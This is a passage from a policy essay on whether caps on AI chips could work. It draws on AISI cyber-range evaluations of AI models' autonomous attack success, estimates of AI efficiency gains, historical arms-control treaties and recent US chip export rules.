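The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has varied both the model and the budget in tests that are closer to a strategic contest. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model tries to complete an attack. The best known, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

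In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* compared models on a 32-step cyber range, where each could use up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

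All the models had the same token limit, so the differences in their results came from the models themselves. But no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, as AISI noted in *More compute, more capability*. An owner limited to 10 million tokens per attempt would have seen even the best model fail every time, and might have concluded that it couldn't carry out the attack.

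Someone whose model succeeds in three of ten attempts can also try again. Six attempts would include at least one success 88 per cent of the time. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, who could then block later ones. AISI points out that its range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Repeated attempts are therefore worth more in the simulation than they would be against a well-run organisation.

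AISI has measured the effect of tokens more precisely on its *narrow* tasks, which each test a single skill. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which it wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Each equal gain therefore takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. About 8 per cent of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, out of a maximum budget of 50 million. An attempt with the maximum budget cost only about \$10 on average.

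AISI measured the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost falls at first as the token budget grows, because very short attempts rarely succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An owner with plenty of chips would do better to stop those attempts and start new ones.

Another measure of the gain is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. AISI found that raising the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the leading models' horizon about sevenfold, from roughly two hours to 14. If smaller increases follow the same pattern, a sixfold increase in tokens would roughly triple the horizon.

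This allows a rough comparison with better models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, developers would need about eight months to triple it. The trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens, which would shorten this to about five months. So on these tasks, using six times as many tokens would be equivalent to roughly five to eight months of progress in models. The average American lead over China is seven months on Epoch AI's index.

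That would make the two kinds of advantage about equal, but the calculation is uncertain. AISI said in May that its longest narrow task takes a person 12 hours, so it probably could not test a 14-hour horizon directly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also improved faster than the earlier trend. The comparison assumes that the state with more chips uses its whole advantage for longer attempts.

AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes a chart of AISI's results on The Last Ones. The line for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, flattens early, while the lines for the newest models climb steeply beyond a million tokens. Extra chips are therefore more useful to a state with a good model, while a state with an old model may run out of useful things to do with its chips.

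Cheap models complicate this. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated that an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about \$85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, \$46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model at cyber tasks. But 71 DeepSeek attempts could be made for the price of one Opus attempt. If each had a 1 per cent chance of finishing, the chance that at least one would finish is about 50 per cent, but the low price wouldn't matter if the model had no chance of finishing. AISI ran ten attempts per model, far too few to tell these cases apart.

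The clearest evidence that model quality matters comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and with a gap this large, running a few more copies of it is unlikely to change the result.

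The better model was also cheaper to use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a success as \$168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and \$429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model took 15.4 hours and the older one 42.6. On the same budget, the newer model could complete about two and a half times as many attacks, so the improvement in quality also produced an advantage in numbers.

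Zero Energy was still easier than a real target. Help Net Security reports that nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions helped all the models, however, and Sol still failed.

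Outside computer security, extra tokens help much more on some tasks than on others. AISI found that raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

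### More code, but few more products

Tests end when the model solves the problem. In a company or a government, somebody then has to use the solution, which can take longer than producing it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

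One possible explanation is Amdahl's law. Suppose developers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and did everything else at the old pace. A 30 per cent rise in releases would then mean that writing code had been about 36 per cent of the work. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by 56 per cent. It is also possible that much of the extra code wasn't very useful or hadn't yet reached a product.

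The downloads reflect a different kind of limit. People have only so much use for new software and only so much time to try it, however much is written. Governments would have similar problems. An intelligence agency with a million copies of a model could translate every message it intercepts, but its analysts could read only a few of them. A cyber defence agency could find thousands of flaws in hospital software, but the hospitals would still have to install the repairs.

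More copies could take over some of this work too, by summarising the messages or testing the repairs. The limit would then be the work people insisted on doing themselves. How much they kept may depend as much on policy as on technology, and a government that let its models make more decisions would get more out of the same number of chips.

### Comparing an older model with a newer one

Adding copies and compute helps most when there are many separate tasks that the model can already do and somebody can use the results. It also helps with hard problems when the model has some chance of success, a computer can check the answer and failed attempts do little harm.

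Extra copies and compute help much less with a long chain of decisions in which each depends on the one before. A military campaign plan is mostly such a chain. It also can't be checked automatically, and there may be only one chance to carry it out.

Many of the strategic cases fall between these. An attack on a defended network involves a chain of decisions, but an attacker can try many networks at once. AI research includes many experiments that can run side by side, but researchers have to choose the next ones based on the results. The important number for such cases is how much more computation an older model needs to match a newer one, and none of these experiments measured it over a wide enough range.

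A suitable experiment would give the same tasks to two models released about seven months apart. The newer model would get a fixed amount of computation, and the older one would get 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times that amount. At each level, the experimenters would try both longer attempts and more attempts. They should measure computation in hours of chip time, because the price of a token also depends on what a company chooses to charge.

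If the older model caught up with about five times the computation, a state with six times as many chips could make up for being seven months behind, so a limit on chips would matter. If the older model stopped improving before it caught up, the state with the better model would keep its lead on those tasks, and the other state could gain little by adding chips without improving its model.

The experiment wouldn't be especially expensive. A thousand attempts on The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 would cost about \$85,000, well under half of what Epoch AI spent on the Erdős problems. But the network would need active defenders who have their own AI systems and learn from failed attacks. The experimenters could then separately vary the number of chips each side has, to find out whether extra copies help the attacker more than the defender.

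A similar test for AI research would cost far more, because the agents would need chips for their experiments as well as for their thinking. A test for military planning could use war games, but the results would depend heavily on the game designers' beliefs about how a war would go.

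## Chip counts compared with warhead counts

A limit on chips is useful only if a given number of chips still provides roughly the same capability a few years later. Arms-control negotiators have dealt with this problem for a century, because weapons improve too. They have counted ships' tonnage, launchers and warheads, and some of these counts remained much better measures of military strength than others.

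### What the treaties counted

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships. Britain and the United States could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. If the treaty had limited only the number of ships, every navy would have built bigger ones. The negotiators also capped each new capital ship at 35,000 tons and its guns at 16 inches, so no navy could put its whole allowance into a few very large ships. They also had to define a ship's weight, which included the crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel, since counting fuel would have put navies that had to cross oceans at a disadvantage.

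These limits had gaps. A cruiser could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but total cruiser tonnage was not limited until 1930, and the large navies built many cruisers close to the maximum size. The tonnage limit on aircraft carriers did not cover the capability of their aircraft. The American carrier *Lexington* joined the fleet in 1927, when naval aircraft were biplanes. In 1942 its dive bombers and torpedo planes helped sink a Japanese carrier in the Coral Sea.

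Fifty years after the Washington treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar mistake with missiles. Their 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes on submarines. Satellites could photograph these, and the early agreements relied largely on satellite images for verification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). But a photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads its missile carries.

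By then, engineers had developed *MIRVs* (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile deliver several warheads to separate targets. The United States had 1,710 launchers in 1972 and about as many at the end of the decade, but by the end of the decade it had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles. If the other 664 missiles could each attack one target, the whole force could attack about 7,300 targets, up from 1,710 before MIRVs. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried up to ten warheads.

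Later treaties tried to count the warheads. SALT II, which the US Senate never approved, set a separate limit for missiles with MIRVs. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted towards the limit. START I, signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, such as ten for the Soviet SS-18, and limited each side to 6,000 by this count. The assigned number was sometimes wrong for an individual missile, but a state could no longer add warheads without using up its allowance.

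New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It counted the warheads actually on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry 20 cruise missiles. "Deployed" usually means ready to launch, as Baker explains, so warheads in storage were outside the limit. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the US government has since failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

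All of these treaties limited one part of a simple product:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{units counted} \times \text{effect per unit}$$

A limit on the number of units fails when the effect of each unit can rise a lot. Negotiators can limit the effect of each unit as well, as they did with the size of guns, or they can count something closer to the effect, as they did when they moved from launchers to warheads.

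In a few cases, the effect per unit is almost constant for physical reasons. Under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, inspectors track uranium and plutonium because getting the material is the hardest step in making a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency still uses 8 kilograms as the amount a state would need for its first weapon. AI chips are also hard to obtain, but there is no known minimum amount of computation for a given piece of intellectual work.

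### How quickly a fixed stock of chips gains copies

An owner with computing power $C$ can run $n = C/c$ copies if each uses $c$. Suppose better software divides $c$ by a factor $g$ every year, so that the same work takes less computation. After $t$ years, an owner with the same chips can run

$$n_t = \frac{C}{c_0/g^t} = n_0\,g^t$$

The number of copies grows 27-fold in three years if $g$ is 3, and 1,000-fold if $g$ is 10. Under SALT I's freeze, the number of targets American missiles could attack grew about fourfold in a decade, so a freeze on chips could become ineffective much faster.

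To keep the number of copies constant, the parties would have to reduce the cap by the same factor:

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

Here is what would happen to a cap that started at a million chips:

| Years after signing | $g$ = 1.7 | $g$ = 3 | $g$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 590,000 | 330,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 350,000 | 110,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 37,000 | 1,000 |

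New START gave the two sides seven years to reach its limits. At $g$ = 3, a million chips would fall to 457 over the same period. Every year the owners would have to shut down two thirds of their remaining chips, most of them in good working order. Customers would still get the same amount of service, since each remaining chip would do more, but there would be no capacity to meet growing demand for AI.

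Baker recognises the problem for rules on training and suggests lowering the threshold for oversight as algorithms become more efficient. Lowering a threshold is easier than reducing a stock of chips, because it brings more training runs under the rules without requiring anyone to scrap hardware. In both cases the parties have to agree on $g$.

### Why estimates of efficiency differ

Estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. They measure different things. Many concern the computation needed to train a model, but the number of copies of a model that can run depends on the computation needed to run each one.

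Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the saving in training. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Within a family of models that a developer had trained in the same way, they measured how much capability rose with the logarithm of training compute, which they called $k$. They then measured how much the leading models gained each year beyond what extra compute could explain, $\Delta b$. The yearly saving is

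$$e^{\Delta b/k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

So each year, training a model of a given ability takes about a sixth of the computation it took the year before. The range runs from no saving to a 50-fold saving. Much of the uncertainty comes from $k$, for which the researchers had data from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold saving and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold one, and they don't know why the two differ so much.

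A larger figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the race for superintelligence. For each level of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far. The median line gives a 16-fold saving per year, and an average with subjective weights gives about 60-fold. The forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. These rates measure *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. Followers have an advantage here because they can train on a better model's answers.

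The tenfold estimate mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives a range of 2 to 50 and lists several reasons to doubt the estimate. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so tenfold yearly progress would make its training about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, although the two designs are not very different. Better training data might explain much of the gain. Another explanation is that new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment, a modern design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one at $10^{15}$ FLOP, but 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP.

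Studies of prices come closer to the cost of running a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running whole tests, which accounts for how many tokens each model writes. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Some of that came from competition and better hardware. To remove the effect of competition, the paper looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so nobody can charge much more than the cost of the chips. Dividing by the improvement in hardware then left a factor of about 3 a year, which is the closest available measure of $g$.

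The rate of decline varies widely around this average. On a test of graduate-level science, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The number of copies that can do difficult work might therefore grow very fast while the number that can do easy work grows slowly.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. Using more than 21,000 list prices, it estimated that the price per token for models of equal quality fell by about 40 per cent a year (a factor of 1.7) from January 2025 to July 2026. Half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task.

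Zhu's result differs from the others partly because Zhu's index follows all the models on sale, whereas most other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu's estimate also depends on how far apart the models are on the quality scale. When Zhu removed six tests whose questions might have leaked into training data, the models stayed in almost the same order, but under one method the estimated annual fall shrank from 53 to 30 per cent.

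The steepest declines are in prices that aren't adjusted for competition or hardware. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) cites a fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance from \$20 to \$0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Buyers care about these prices, but a company can cut its price without using its chips any more efficiently.

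| Source | What becomes cheaper | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A token of given quality, at list price | 1.7 (1.1–2.4) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a test to a given score, without competition and hardware | About 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, at market prices | 5–10 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training a model of given ability | 6 (1–50) |
| Epoch AI | Training, including post-training | 10 (2–50) |
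| MIRI | Training a model to match an existing one | 16–60 |

For an agreement that caps chips, an estimate towards the lower end seems more likely to be right. Running costs have fallen partly because developers trained small models for much longer, so that they could do the work of larger ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates that making a model ten times cheaper to run in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Owners with a fixed stock of chips could do less of this. Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, combines four estimates, giving most weight to the cost of running models, and arrives at a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5.

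That range is still too wide for a treaty. If the parties reduce the cap on the assumption that $g$ is 3 but it is actually 6, each side will have eight times as many copies as intended after three years. If $g$ is actually 1.7, each side will have less than a fifth of the intended number, and the companies that lost their chips will be angry.

Efficiency gains might also accelerate if AI does much of the research. In Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. A figure above 2 could sustain this acceleration without new chips, if AI also learned to do new kinds of research quickly enough. The 95 per cent interval extends well below and well above 2. If efficiency did accelerate in this way, a chip cap that shrank by a fixed percentage every year would fall further and further behind.

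Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI should concentrate on efficiency, and calculates that lowering the return on efficiency research by 6 per cent would be enough to prevent a runaway acceleration in the central case. Such a reduction would be difficult to write into a treaty because, as Huntington argued, governments have little control over what scientists discover.

### Copies of the newest models

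The number of copies that can do today's work grows from $n_0$ to $n_0\,g^t$. An owner might prefer to use the gains to run better models, and so far developers have increased the compute their leading models use by more than the gains saved. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models on tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. If a state always ran the newest model at full effort, a fixed stock of chips would support fewer copies each year.

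Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that leading models cost about 3 per cent as much as a person on the longest tasks they can complete in half of their attempts, and that this share has not increased. If that is right, and the cost of computing power has not changed much, a fixed stock of leading chips does about as many human hours of work as before, but the work is harder.

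A chip count therefore doesn't determine what work a state can do. After three years under a cap, a state might run 27 times as many copies of an old model, or get a similar amount of work from a much better one. A warhead limit was simpler in this respect, because a state could not turn a thousand old warheads into a hundred that could do something new.

### Newer chips and memory

If an agreement capped the number of chips, states would replace old ones with faster ones. Nvidia's A100, announced in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2,250 trillion, so speed per chip rose by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that rate continued and software became three times as efficient each year, a fixed number of chips could run nearly 120 times as many copies after three years, compared with 27 times from software alone.

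A cap on total processing performance (TPP) handles this problem much better. Under such a cap, a state that bought one B200 would have to retire more than two H100s. The Washington negotiators took the same approach when they limited total tonnage rather than the number of ships.

However, TPP leaves out *memory bandwidth*, the speed at which a chip can read from its memory, which often limits inference. To generate one token for a single copy of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, a chip has to read all 70 billion bytes. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens per second, although its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000. Serving many copies at once narrows this gap but often doesn't close it. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP but reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so it could generate up to about 69 tokens per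 second.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, is a more extreme case. Its TPP is 2,368, about 15 per cent of an H100's, but its memory is faster, at 4 trillion bytes per second. Under a cap on TPP, a state could replace one H100 with almost seven H20s within the same TPP allowance and have eight times the memory bandwidth. It could probably run more copies of a model than the TPP figure suggests, though not eight times as many, because arithmetic speed becomes the limit once each chip serves enough copies.

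TPP also doesn't reflect gains from using shorter numbers. If a developer converts a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second when running it, but the chip's TPP stays the same.

An agreement could limit total bandwidth as well as TPP, much as the naval treaty limited guns as well as tonnage. Chip designers would then work on whatever remained unlimited, such as memory size or the connections between chips. The parties would need to revise the limits as new designs appeared, but this would be more manageable than keeping up with software progress, because experts can check a new chip's specification.

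### When more stops helping

Beyond a certain point, extra warheads add very little to deterrence. A state deters a nuclear attack by having a *secure second strike*, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing one. Suppose a state needs 100 warheads to survive an attack, and expects 20 per cent of its arsenal to do so. Then 500 are enough, and another 500 do nothing more to deter an attack. The state would do better to hide its weapons, for instance on submarines, as Britain does with its entire force.

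More warheads can still help a state destroy the other side's weapons before they are launched. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, one missile with ten MIRVs can threaten five silos. That was a large part of the worry about MIRVs. But a state whose submarines are safe doesn't have to match every increase, so the superpowers could accept equal limits without knowing exactly how many warheads the other side had.

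No similar point is known for AI. Particular jobs do reach one. For example, a program has a limited number of flaws, and once copies of a model have found them, more copies won't help. But a state can move its copies to another job. Epoch AI asked in October 2026 whether there would be work for hundreds of millions of agents, since the chips now on order could support more agents than the United States has workers.

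For AI research, Tadepalli's model does contain a limit. Let $L$ be the amount of research that human researchers can do alone, $\alpha$ the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and $\sigma$ a number that says how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others. Even with unlimited copies, total research cannot exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for $\sigma$, AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, however many chips are available. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. The gain from adding chips therefore levels off for any given AI model, but a better model makes the limit much higher. Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for AI research, and if it is zero, the two limits fall to twofold and tenfold. This calculation also leaves out the chips that researchers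 need for experiments.

Nuclear deterrence may still limit the political power that AI can provide. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a nuclear-armed state can threaten to escalate if a rival endangers its territory or government, so the outcome depends less on who has more resources than on who is willing to run greater risks. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has only limited leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. A six-to-one advantage in chips might provide no more leverage than that.

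They name three ways AI could remove this limit. A state could use it to find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, to disable the networks that carry launch orders, or to build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. Submarines make the first very hard. Radar hardly works in seawater, there are tens of millions of square miles of ocean to search, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find them all. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors, but the rival could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys.

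More chips would probably help this search only to a limited extent, because extra copies can analyse the signals more thoroughly but can't recover a sound that no sensor picked up. The attacker would also have to trust the result, and Lalwani doubts that a president would act on an AI system's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

One historical exception is that the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, when they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. Lalwani also acknowledges that very rapid AI progress could change the conclusion, because rivals would have no time to develop countermeasures. Still, this is a strong argument against treating a lead in chips as a decisive advantage over another nuclear power. It doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, and nuclear powers could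 still use AI against each other for spying, economic competition and attacks too small to justify nuclear retaliation.

### Shares and totals

A chip count might tell the parties who is ahead even when it no longer tells them how much either side can do. If states A and B have $C_A$ and $C_B$ in chips, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the numbers of copies each can run per chip, then

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B} = \frac{C_A}{C_B} \times \frac{e_A}{e_B}$$

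If both sides are equally efficient, the last term is 1, so the balance stays the same even when both have a thousand times as many copies.

If B's software stays a fixed time behind A's, the ratio is wrong by a constant factor. With a delay of seven months, China's average lag in model ability, A could run 1.9 times as many copies as B on the same number of chips at $g$ = 3, and 3.8 times as many at $g$ = 10. The parties could allow for a steady difference, but they would struggle with a secret discovery that suddenly made one side several times more efficient.

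Open-weight models make a large difference in efficiency less likely, because both sides can use them. In November 2025, according to Gundlach and colleagues, these models offered the best value at most low and middle price levels, and only the very best scores usually required a closed model. A shortage of chips might even make the weaker side more efficient than the stronger one.

The Washington treaty limited the tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, and kept all three from building as much as they could afford. An AI agreement could keep the ratio fixed for years and revise the totals more often. But agreeing on the ratio might be the hardest part. Japan came to resent its smaller share, demanded an equal limit, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China would probably not accept one sixth of the American total, and the United States would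 probably not accept equality.

Fixed shares also don't reduce dangers that depend on absolute numbers. If copies of a model can cause a disaster by accident, or a small group can misuse them, it doesn't help that both governments' stocks have grown in proportion.

Undeclared chips also become more important. Suppose a state declares a million chips and hides 10,000. At $g$ = 3, after three years the hidden chips could run as many copies as 270,000 chips could at the start. If the declared stock stayed at a million, the hidden chips would still be 1 per cent of it. But if the parties had reduced the cap to 37,000 to keep the number of copies constant, the hidden chips would equal more than a quarter of the declared stock.

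## Rules and proposals that count chips

No state has agreed to limit its own AI chips. The United States limits the chips that companies in other countries can buy or rent, and since January 2025 it has written three rules that do so by quantity. Researchers have also drafted treaties that would have inspectors find and watch AI chips worldwide. Most of the people behind these rules and drafts wanted to control who trains advanced models. They gave much less attention to how many copies of a model a state can run, although a limit on chips restricts that too.

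### An allocation for every country

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. Earlier American controls had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips away from the armed forces and intelligence services of certain countries. The new rule dealt with large quantities sent anywhere. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that varied among three groups of countries.

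Companies from 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy as many chips as they liked if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The existing strict controls stayed in place for China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country received the same allocation for 2025 to 2027 regardless of population, so India and Iceland each had a limit of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

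Exporters could exceed the allocation with small orders, which needed only a notice to the Bureau, and data centre operators could get many more chips if they met strict security conditions and became "validated" users. According to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a validated company from an allied country could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside certain countries. The Bureau measured that computing power by adding up the TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, whereas it counted chips towards a country's allocation by their destination.

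The purpose was to keep the clusters that can train the most advanced models in countries where theft and smuggling were less likely. The Bureau expected companies elsewhere to be able to develop any model "short of the frontier" within their allocation. It put no new restrictions on using models over the internet. A Brazilian bank could therefore have used a million copies of an American model running in Texas without any counting towards Brazil's allocation.

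The allocation did limit how many copies could run on chips in Brazil. At the rate calculated earlier from DeepSeek's figures, 50,000 H100s could run at most about 4.5 million copies of its V3 model. In a serious crisis, these might be the only copies the Brazilian government could rely on, since the US government could cut off access to the copies in Texas.

The American chip industry's trade association complained that the rule's country quotas covered a vast range of mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster (SIA, 2025). This is a fair criticism of a limit on training, because a company with 50,000 chips in one building can train a very capable model, while hundreds of companies with a few hundred chips each would find it much harder. But the scattered chips can run about as many copies as the ones in the single building, so the objection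 about cluster size would be much weaker against a rule meant to limit copies.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, when the Bureau announced that it would not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The rule therefore never tested whether officials could keep an accurate running total for more than a hundred countries.

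### Half of American sales

The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect in January 2026 and applies to direct sales to China. The Bureau now considers licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The newer B200 doesn't qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

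For each product, the rule also caps the total TPP that exporters can send to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. The calculation runs from the product's first shipment to American customers to the date of the licence application. If American customers had bought a million H200s, for example, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000. That would be ten times India's three-year allocation under the Diffusion rule, and it would increase China's estimated total of two million H100-equivalents by a quarter.

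The Bureau's stated aim was to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The rule can't guarantee this, because it sets a ratio for each product rather than for the two countries' total computing power. Chinese companies may buy up to half as many H200s as American companies, and also up to half as many of AMD's MI325X, a rival chip. They may also own any number of Chinese chips. When American customers switch from the H200 to newer chips, the ceiling on H200 sales to China stops rising, even if American computing power is growing faster than ever.

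Still, the rule has some features that a treaty could copy. It limits total performance instead of the number of chips. It accounts for memory bandwidth, which TPP leaves out, though only as a condition that each chip has to meet. Before export, an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each batch to check that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. The exporter must also report its American sales, list any customers from China and several other countries who will use the chips remotely, and confirm that the chips are not for military use.

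The volume limit doesn't seem to have held back sales, since orders seem to have been far below it. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies had placed few orders for H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Counting the chips that a company rents

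Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them in other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that by November 2026, rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power and a third of the computing power it could use to train the most advanced models.

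The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that it will give Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule also applies to access by companies from other embargoed countries. The Bureau released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

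Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* converts this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while ChinaTalk converts it to about 760 H100s. (The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) The two figures are consistent if VOA's chip is the B200:

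$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 333 \text{ B200s} \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}840} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}$$

This threshold depends on who uses the chips, whereas the allocations in the Diffusion rule counted chips by destination. Suppose a Norwegian company owns 5,000 H100s. It is below the threshold if Chinese customers rent 700 of them and above it if they rent 800, although the building contains the same chips in both cases. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland would count as Chinese, because a customer's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

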